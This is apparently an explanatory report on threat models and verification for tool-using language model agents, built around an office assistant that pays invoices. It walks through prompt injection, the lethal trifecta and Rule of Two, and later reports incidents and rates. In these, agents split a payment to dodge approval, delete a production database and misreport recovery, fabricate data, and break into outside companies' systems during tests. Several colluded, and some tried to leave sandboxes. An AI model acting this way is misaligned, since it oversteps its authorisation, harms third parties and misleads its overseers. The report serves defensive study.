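# Threat models and verification for language model agents that use tools

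## What a language model agent is and how it works

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until the task ends or something stops the loop. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, read a file, run a command or make a payment. Other software, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and applies limits.

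*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes agents from chatbots by what the user delegates. A chatbot's user asks a question and reads the response, while an agent's user delegates a task of several steps, which the system carries out by inspecting files, executing commands and creating or changing documents. An agent's mistake can therefore cause harm directly, for example by emptying an account, whereas a chatbot's mistake can only mislead its reader.

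The loop comes from research of the early 2020s. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) credit ReAct, in which a model alternated between written reasoning and actions and read the result of each action, and Toolformer, which studied how a model can learn when to call outside software and how to use the values it returns. They also conclude from SWE-agent, a later coding system whose designers created commands and feedback specifically for the model, that such a redesign can change what an agent achieves even when the model stays the same. A test score for an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, and a company that replaces either one has a different agent.

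Companies now sell agents to the general public. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In June, OpenAI had reported 5 million for Codex alone in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

### One turn of the loop

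A turn begins when a user sends a request and ends when control returns to the user. The loop may run once or hundreds of times during a turn.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the input the model will receive. In Codex, the context contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool and its inputs, notes on file permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant (the model's own earlier output).

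The harness then sends the context to the model. Software on the provider's servers converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates more tokens, and the software converts them back into text. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The model often writes a plan or some reasoning first.

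Next the harness parses the tool call to extract the tool's name and inputs, then runs the corresponding code. This is the only step at which text becomes action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When an agent sends an email, the model writes the name of an email tool, an address and a message. If the harness discarded that text, no email would be sent. Agents that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard work the same way. The model receives screenshots and writes clicks and keystrokes as text, which the harness carries out.

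The observation is whatever the tool returns, such as a file, a web page or an error message. The harness appends it to the context and sends the entire context to the model again. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each request contains the previous one in full plus the new items, because the harness does not rely on the server to store the conversation. At step forty, the model has access to step one only because the harness has sent its text again. Resending everything gets expensive, and it is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for input and output together. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter version, which may omit an instruction such as "check with me before paying the landlord".

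The loop normally stops when the model's output contains no tool call. It can also stop early, for reasons that Anthropic lists as a limit on output length, a preset stop sequence and a refusal by the model. Anthropic leaves the builder's software to handle each of these. A run that hits a limit partway through may leave its task unfinished, for example after paying only some of a batch of invoices.

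Where a tool runs determines who can check a call before it takes effect. Most calls on Anthropic's platform go to tools that the application builder wrote and operates, so the builder's harness can check each call before running it. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution in a loop on its own servers, and the builder's software usually receives those calls together with their results, too late to block them. The model receives a description of each of the builder's tools and, after a call, the result, but not the tool's code. If a payment tool's description omits that payments are final, the model may have no other source for that fact.

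Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the same loop as a set of functions. At step $t$ the world is in some state $S_t$, of which the agent receives only a part, the observation $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$. The agent updates its memory,

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1}),$$

from the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from its last action. In a simple agent this memory is just the context. The model then produces a plan and after it an action,

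$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The action moves the world to a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle starts again.

As the notation shows, the agent never observes the full state. An invoice in the mailbox is evidence of a debt, but the agent cannot observe the debt itself. The sign $\sim$ means that the plan and action are drawn at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same mailbox can differ, and one good run is only weak evidence that the next will be good.

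### An office assistant

The example used from here on is a small firm's office assistant, an agent that can read email, the calendar and the firm's files, send email and pay invoices. Similar products are on sale. OpenAI's "dots" are personal agents that work across a customer's apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that detects a price drop on a recent purchase, checks the shop's price-match rules and starts a refund request once the customer approves. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026).

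Suppose the firm's office manager types "pay this month's invoices". The trajectory is the full record, in order, of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and observations that follow. A short trajectory might look like this, with one row for each pass through the loop.

| Pass | Output of the model | Action of the harness | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brief plan, then a call to the email search tool for invoices received this month | Runs the search on the mail server | Three invoices: stationery, €240; cleaning, €610; rent, €2,900 |
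| 2 | A call to the file tool for the supplier ledger | Fetches the file | Stationery and cleaning are unpaid, with a bank account on record for each; rent went out on the 1st |
| 3 | Two calls to the payment tool, for €240 and €610 | Compares both calls with the firm's payment rule, then submits them to the bank | Two payment references |
| 4 | A message that reports two payments and explains why the rent needed none | Finds no tool call, shows the message and ends the turn | None |

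The office manager sees only the last message, which is the least important product of the run. The main output is the €850 payment from the firm's account. Bolin makes the same point about coding agents, whose main output is often the code they write or edit on the user's machine, while the closing message only marks the end of the turn. If the model had skipped the ledger in pass 2, it could have paid the rent twice and closed with an equally confident message.

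### Threat model, trust boundary, policy and verification

A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, from whom or what, and what the attacker or failure is assumed to be able to do. For the office assistant, what needs protection might be the firm's money and the contents of its mailbox. The attacker might be a stranger who can send the firm any email with any attachment, but who has no password and cannot alter the harness. The model might also misread an honest invoice without any attacker involved. Every claim that an agent is safe depends on its threat model. This one leaves out a bookkeeper who can edit the ledger, and a defence that stops the stranger may do nothing against the bookkeeper.

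Trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The trajectory crosses one in pass 1, when the text of the invoices, which outsiders wrote, enters the context alongside the office manager's request. On Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool results inside a message with the user role, although in a separate type of block. The trajectory crosses another boundary in pass 3, when the model sends the payment calls to the harness. The harness is more trusted than the model's output because the builder wrote the harness and can inspect its code, while the output depends on everything in the context, including the outsiders' text.

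The payment rule in pass 3 is a policy, meaning a precise rule that states which tool calls the harness may run and under what conditions. The firm's policy could be "pay only accounts that appear in the supplier ledger, up to €1,000 per invoice, and ask a person about anything else". A program can apply that rule to a tool call and get a yes or a no. An instruction to be careful with payments, placed in the model's standing instructions, is not a policy, because the model may not follow it. Machine learning researchers also use "policy" for the function $\pi$ above, by which an agent picks its actions, but from here on the word always means the rule.

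Even a well-made policy governs only one of the decisions that lead to a payment. Zhu and Cai distinguish the action the model proposes, the harness's decision under the policy, and the final authorisation by the service that carries out the action. The bank can still refuse a payment that the harness has allowed. Zhu and Cai also warn that a series of calls can add up to something impermissible even when each call is allowed. Ten payments of €900 to one supplier would each pass the firm's current rule, so if the firm wants to prevent this, it has to add a limit on the monthly total to the policy.

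Verification means establishing, by proof, check or test, that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer could prove from the harness's code that no payment call reaches the bank without passing the policy. An accountant could check the bank statement against the ledger after each run. A tester could give the assistant a few hundred simulated mailboxes and count how often it pays every open invoice once and nothing else. None of these methods replaces the others. The proof covers every possible run, but it establishes only that payments pass the policy, which would hold even if the assistant paid nobody. The test measures whether the assistant does its task, though only on the mailboxes the tester thought of.

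A model's report on its own work does not count as verification. Zhu and Cai use "verifiable" only for cases in which evidence outside the model's own account can establish success, compliance with policy and important side effects. For the invoices, the bank has such evidence. Other tasks leave less evidence. If the office manager asks for a tactful reply to an angry customer, no outside record shows whether the reply was tactful.

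### The parties

Several organisations and people are involved in those two payments. The model provider trains the model and offers it to others. The application builder combines the model with a harness, tools, permissions and instructions, and sells the result as an office assistant. The deploying organisation is the firm, which connects the assistant to its own mail and bank account and decides which employees may use it. The office manager is the user. Tool suppliers, such as the mail host and the bank, run the services that the tools call.

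One company often has more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains the model inside dots and also builds the product. Anthropic supplies both the model and the tool when Claude uses Anthropic's own web search. A firm that writes its own harness is both the builder and the deploying organisation. The sections on responsibility cover what each party owes the others, but the division of roles also matters technically because no party controls the whole system.

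Codex users can add tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting applications to tools. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach. The sandbox does not cover the added tools, which, Bolin notes, "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". Anyone who adds one relies on whatever limits its supplier built in, and may not know what they are.

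Zhu and Cai describe an agent system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$: the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They deliberately exclude people and institutions that neither delegated anything nor operated the system but can still bear the consequences of the agent's actions. They argue that these parties therefore need separate channels for notice, objection and remedy. The office assistant can affect many such parties, including the job applicant whose letter is in the mailbox, the client whose meeting is in the calendar, and the cleaning company, which sent an invoice to a customer and never agreed to have an agent process it. If the €610 goes to the wrong account, the cleaning company may not learn about the agent until it asks about the missing payment.

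## How the ability to act changes the threat model

A chatbot's threat model mostly concerns what its text reveals or leads a reader to believe. When a language model agent can use tools, the threat model must also cover every system those tools can change, such as a bank account or a mail server.

### A false invoice in two systems

Suppose a stranger emails the firm an invoice for €780 in the cleaning company's name, but with the stranger's own bank account on it. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which long predates language models, and the invoice contains no hidden instructions.

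In the first case, the office manager pastes the invoice into a chatbot without tools and asks whether it looks right. The model wrongly answers that it does, but no money has moved. The office manager still has to log in to the bank, type an unfamiliar account number and confirm the payment, and may remember while doing so that the cleaners have already sent this month's bill. If the office manager pays anyway, the firm loses €780, and the chatbot has contributed only bad advice.

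In the second case, the office manager types "pay this month's invoices" to the office assistant, and the firm has not yet adopted a payment policy. The search tool returns the false invoice along with the real ones. The model treats it as a bill for an extra cleaning and writes a payment call with the stranger's account number, which the harness submits to the bank. The model's closing message lists three payments, all to names the office manager knows. A policy of paying only accounts in the supplier ledger would have stopped this payment, because the harness would have found no match and referred it to a person.

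| | Text-only model | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The reader's judgement, and any private text the reader typed in | The mailbox, the files and the bank account as well |
| Who can supply input | The user, who may paste in other people's text | Also anyone who can email the firm or write a page that a tool fetches |
| What an error does | Puts a false statement in front of a reader | Can send money or mail, and can mislead the model at the next step |
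| Person between output and effect | Always, since only the reader can act | Only if the builder, the firm or the bank requires approval |
| Chance of undoing the effect | The reader can ignore the answer | A backup can restore a file, but a sent email is gone and a payment may be hard to recover |
| Chance that someone notices | The reader has the whole answer on screen | The closing message may omit or disguise the error |

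Most agents still work under some restraint. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* gives figures from Anthropic's study of agents on its platform: 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. However, nearly half of the tool use was in software engineering, where people can test and reverse changes fairly easily. An office assistant has a different mix of actions, and in the previous section's trajectory, two of the four tool calls were payments.

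Reading can also have permanent effects. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably withdraw a disclosure. OpenAI proposes judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. The firm's policy still has no monthly limit, so that effect is the loss of the firm's whole balance, paid in instalments to suppliers in the ledger.

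A supervisor may miss a harmful tool call because they see only the final output, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of thirty experts. Another company may hold the logs, the agent may act faster than anyone can review, and a confident account of the work can make a supervisor less critical. In the case of the false invoice, the first sign of trouble might be a line on the bank statement weeks later.

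Chat systems and agents share some risks, and may even use the same model. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that chat systems also produce harmful content, deceptive answers and bad advice. They argue that agency makes these failures more severe, gives attackers more ways in and lets one failure set off others. The assistant also doesn't make the firm's older precautions obsolete. If the office manager used to telephone a supplier before paying into a new account, the reason for the call still applies.

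Chat systems with retrieval lie between the two. Ordinary software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's context. The system cannot pay anyone, but outsiders' text now enters the context, often next to private documents. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists more than a dozen products that had flaws of this kind, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. He explains that loading an image or offering a link can be enough to leak data, even without an email tool. The web address can contain the stolen data, which the attacker's server receives when the image loads or the user clicks the link.

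### Four sources of harm

The false invoice came from a stranger, but harm can also come from people with more access, or without any attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes outsiders who use the system as a customer would, people who write content the agent reads, suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and outside services that an attacker has taken over. Grouped by the access they need, these form three sources of harm: malicious users, third parties who control content, and compromised tools or components. Insiders belong with the users if they misuse the assistant and with the components if they reconfigure it. The agent's own errors and unwanted conduct are a fourth source.

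A malicious user can send the agent requests but cannot change the harness. The assets to protect are those that the agent can reach but the user should not. For example, a trainee at a firm might be allowed to book meetings through the firm's assistant but not to see salaries or make payments. If the assistant uses a single login with access to everything, the trainee may be able to do both by asking. Outsiders can also be victims, for example if the trainee has the assistant send fraudulent mail from the firm's address. A text-only model would only draft the mail, and the trainee would still have to send it.

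A third party who controls content can attack without using the agent, just by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page, a PDF or a calendar invitation. The user is then a victim, and the assets at risk are everything the user has entrusted to the agent, which for the firm means its mailbox, files and money. The false invoice is an attack of this kind. So is indirect prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions that the model follows as though its user had given them.

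An attacker who compromises a tool or component controls part of the system, such as a plugin, a software package, the model's weights or an outside service. The assets at risk are the credentials the agent holds, the machine it runs on and the accuracy of its observations. Suppose an attacker takes over the service that hosts the supplier ledger, which now returns the stranger's account number for the cleaning company. The payment policy that would have blocked the false invoice now lets it through, because the harness compares the payment with the altered ledger.

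An agent can cause harm through its own error or unwanted conduct using only the permissions that the builder and the firm have granted, and everything those permissions cover is at risk. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI compares the agent with an employee, who recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone else, and with conventional software, which stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewal is part of its task.

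Screening incoming text for malicious instructions would not help with the subscription, because it involved no such instructions. Willison treats accidents of this kind, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, as a separate problem from prompt injection, which worries him more. That ranking is defensible because an attacker can look for the worst possible outcome and repeat whatever works. For a firm whose assistant has broad permissions and reads little outside mail, accidents may be the larger risk.

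### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of harm, data theft. Its three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a document. An attacker who gets text into the context therefore has a good chance of making the agent collect private data and send it out. If any one of the three elements is missing, the theft fails.

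A single tool can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents. It could read public issues filed by anyone, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

Willison puts little trust in products that try to detect malicious text. Their sellers often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can easily send 14 emails, and if each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$.

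Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and extends it from theft to other actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

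An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

The office assistant fails both tests. It reads strangers' email (A), has access to the mailbox, the ledger and the bank (B), and sends mail and makes payments (C). To satisfy the Rule of Two, the firm could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from known senders, but it would then miss invoices from new suppliers. It could restrict C by having the office manager approve each payment and email. Removing B would cut off the mailbox and the bank account, which the assistant needs to do its work.

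The firm has to consider harms besides theft of the mailbox. The table applies both tests to six cases, and in each one the agent has only the capabilities the harm requires.

| Harm | Does the trifecta give a warning? | Does the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email leads the agent to send out the firm's mail | Yes | Yes |
| A false invoice leads it to pay a stranger | No, because money leaves but private data does not | Yes, because the bank is a sensitive system |
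| A stranger's email leads it to delete the firm's accounts, with no outward channel | No | Yes, because deletion changes state |
| A stranger's email leads it to delete a folder of public brochures, the only thing it can reach | No | No, unless the brochures count as sensitive |
| It misreads the ledger and pays the rent twice, with no outside input | No | No |
| A trainee uses it to look up salaries | No | No |

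Meta says that if an agent has A and C but not B, a prompt injection "will result in no meaningful impact". Willison, posting on a forum as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm together even without access to private data. The brochure example supports his objection, because the firm would have to remake the brochures. Meta could answer that anything worth keeping is sensitive. But then almost every agent that can change something would also have B, and its builder could only choose between excluding untrusted input and supervising the agent. Willison considered adding an exception for the combination of A and C, but concluded that it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

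Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats that the rule leaves open, and the double rent payment is one such case. Meta also concedes that approval can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. An office manager who approves a batch of familiar names every month could approve the false invoice too.

Because the rule covers only a single session, it leaves a further gap if the assistant keeps notes. The assistant might read strangers' mail on Monday without being able to make payments, then pay invoices on Tuesday without reading any new mail. Both sessions appear to satisfy the rule, but text from Monday's mail could affect Tuesday's payments through the notes. To close the gap, the builder has to treat the notes as untrustworthy input.

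### Threats named and threats tested

Builders who need a fuller list than three properties can turn to two public catalogues. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. The ten risks are:

1. goal hijacking;
2. tool misuse;
3. abuse of identity and privileges;
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities;
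5. unexpected code execution;
6. poisoning of memory and context;
7. insecure communication between agents;
8. cascading failures;
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents;
10. rogue agents, meaning agents that conceal what they do or act on their own account.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers an agent's own conduct as well as attacks on it. It describes the list as a response to incidents, and its summary gives an example for six of the ten risks, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking. The summary gives no example for the other four, which are identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of trust.

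MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a larger catalogue that deals with adversaries. It records tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage), techniques (how the attacker does it), mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies, which began in 2024, has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

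Several ATLAS entries concern agents specifically. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for discovering an agent's tool definitions and stealing data through its tool calls. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found that common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. A builder who relied on ATLAS alone would have a detailed account of attackers but could overlook harm that involves no attacker, such as an agent paying the rent twice by mistake.

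A place in a catalogue does not show how well researchers have tested a threat. In a review from September 2026, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, compared the threats that the literature names with those that experiments have tried. From 66 studies published since 2022, they derived 32 families of threats. They then selected the studies that had carried out an attack on an agent and released at least some of their materials, such as code or attack prompts. There were 22:

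- 16 tested single agents, and 6 tested systems of several agents;
- 7 tested a defence, although the count does not show whether the attackers adapted to it.

The review also covers 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), 10 of which target single agents. Ten of the 11 come from studies already among the 22, so they add little independent evidence.

The experiments concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Human oversight, compromises that persist across sessions, and governance failures get less attention. The Rule of Two relies on a person's approval when an agent needs all three properties, but such approval is among the less examined parts of the system in these studies.

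Baek and colleagues describe each family of threats with four labels,

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the part of the system affected, $\mathcal{B}$ the trust boundary involved, $\mathcal{P}$ the security property violated and $\mathcal{A}$ the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. Suppose the stranger's invoice did contain instructions for the assistant. They would arrive across the boundary between agent and tool ($\mathcal{B}$) and affect the assistant's reasoning and its actions ($\mathcal{S}$). If they led to a payment, they would violate the integrity of its goal and of its authorisation ($\mathcal{P}$). If they led it to reveal the firm's mail, they would also violate confidentiality, although the way in was the same. A builder who classified attacks only by where they enter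 would miss that difference.

The review also finds that studies define "attack success rate" differently, so the same rate can refer to altered responses in one study and completed payments in another. Baek and colleagues propose three levels. In a model compromise, hostile content changes the model's response, as when the assistant describes the false invoice as verified. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action, so that the assistant writes the payment call. System impact requires a verifiable unauthorised, harmful or lasting change, such as money leaving the account.

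Baek and colleagues left out studies without public materials, so the threats that appear neglected in their counts may have been tested elsewhere. Even the tested threats yield few general rules. In one of the multi-agent studies, agents that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who altered the messages. In another, which measured leaks of personal data, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. These results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different harms.

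## Harm without an attacker: misread goals and exceeded permissions

An agent can do damage while trying to do what its user asked, as with the double rent payment and the subscription renewal in the previous section. Those two harms had different causes, and a precaution against one cause may not prevent harm from another. An agent may fill a gap in its instructions wrongly, act on a false belief about the system it works in, try to get around a block, or report a success that did not occur. "Belief" here means whatever the agent's reasoning and actions take for granted.

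### Four failures

Every instruction leaves something out. Suppose an office manager tells an assistant to "delete the old client files". The assistant takes "old" to mean unopened for a year and deletes a signed contract that is still in force. It had every fact right, including when someone last opened the contract, but it chose a meaning the manager would have rejected instead of asking what "old" meant.

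An agent can cause a similar loss by acting on a false belief, even when the instruction is clear. Suppose the firm keeps a practice copy of the supplier ledger for new staff, and the office manager asks the assistant to empty that copy. The assistant mistakes the real ledger for the practice copy and deletes every supplier. Checking the file's location would have prevented this, but better wording would not have. Some such errors are unavoidable because an agent never observes the full state of the system.

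An agent may also try to get around a block, such as a refused payment or a missing password. The firm's payment policy allows up to €1,000 per invoice and requires a person to approve anything larger. When a repair bill for €1,400 arrives, the harness rejects the assistant's payment call and returns a message that someone must approve it. The assistant then submits two payments of €700, and both go through. It has treated the rejection as a technical fault to work around rather than a requirement for a person's approval.

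Anthropic observed this conduct while training its model Claude Mythos 5. Some tasks on simulated websites were flawed because the intended solution was unavailable. The model sometimes responded by fabricating data, resetting other accounts' passwords or bypassing warnings, and justified this on the grounds that the website was not real. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

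A false report of success usually does less direct damage, but it hides the other failures. If the bank rejects the payment to the cleaning company and the assistant's closing message says it went through, the office manager has no reason to try again. The model may have overlooked the error message, or produced the sentence that normally follows a payment, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Permission and authorisation

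Access permission is what a system lets the agent's account do, while authorisation is what the person entitled to decide has agreed to. The office assistant's login may allow it to delete the whole mailbox, though nobody at the firm has agreed to that. The reverse also happens, as when the office manager wants a €1,400 bill paid and the harness blocks the payment.

In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket. It had no credit card of its own but could access a colleague's. The model noted in its reasoning that using the card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, but went ahead because, in Anthropic's paraphrase, "it's a sandbox anyway". A real shop would also have accepted the card, because it can check the card number but not whether the colleague has agreed.

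A harness also has difficulty determining whether an action is authorised. It can compare a tool call with a list of permissions, but authorisation depends on what people have said, their contracts and unwritten customs. Builders tend to grant broad permissions because they cannot predict what a task will need, so an agent probably holds many permissions that its user has not authorised it to use.

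In July 2025, this gap allowed Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs applications, to delete a customer's production database (the one that holds a live application's data). The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and directed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), which reproduces his posts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports that he had forbidden code changes without his permission.

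The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still save. NDTV reports that he also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and of lying about its tests. The agent said it had "panicked", but a model's answer to a user who asks for an explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

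After seeing Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit states in its current documentation that, for most applications, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. The code freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context, and the database still accepted delete commands. Replit's main fix removed the agent's permission to delete production data, so the customer's data no longer depends on the agent following that instruction.

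### Tests that reached outside companies

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had entered the systems of outside organisations. Many such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine set up for the purpose and find a piece of secret text, the flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reduced their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. An office assistant is not asked to break into systems and runs with its usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often one would do something similar.

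While looking for answers to their test, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel over one week, although each had a separate sandbox.

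Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it traced the intrusion to its models the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

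Several of the failures described above appear in OpenAI's account. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. When a task seemed impossible, the agents searched more widely. Most had already obtained the flag by cheating, but kept going because they believed the scoring program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the further intrusions could not have raised their scores.

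One agent, about to run code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. It continued when another agent posted "GO". The first agent described this as authorisation, but the other agent had no authority to approve anything on Hugging Face's systems. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

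OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above a set capability level use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

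The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

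The search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In all four incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had given it access.

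Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task is solvable and to monitor runs as they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If an agent discovers that it does have access, the instruction still applies, but the false claim may leave it unclear whether any limit remains.

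Meta has released less detail. On 5 August it confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after Irregular, an independent testing firm, inadvertently left the model with internet access (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). An unnamed source cited in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) said the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta said it was investigating. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask Meta's chief executive about containment, the detection of unusual activity and who may approve reduced safeguards. Irregular also built the environments in which Anthropic's incidents took place, so the two developers' cases are not independent evidence of how often such tests go wrong.

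### Measured rates

Developers use simulations to measure how often a model oversteps, because a handful of incidents is too few to establish a rate. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks, had already described milder examples, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for user credentials. After the incidents, Anthropic added new scenarios to its standard pre-release testing.

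One scenario is a capture-the-flag task that the model can complete only by going outside the stated scope. An auditor program simulates the environment and tries to get the model to misbehave. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of scenarios uses ordinary software and data engineering tasks that the model can finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

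| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the engineering tasks, but it committed a severely harmful act in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A builder would learn little from either number alone about how a model will behave with invoices.

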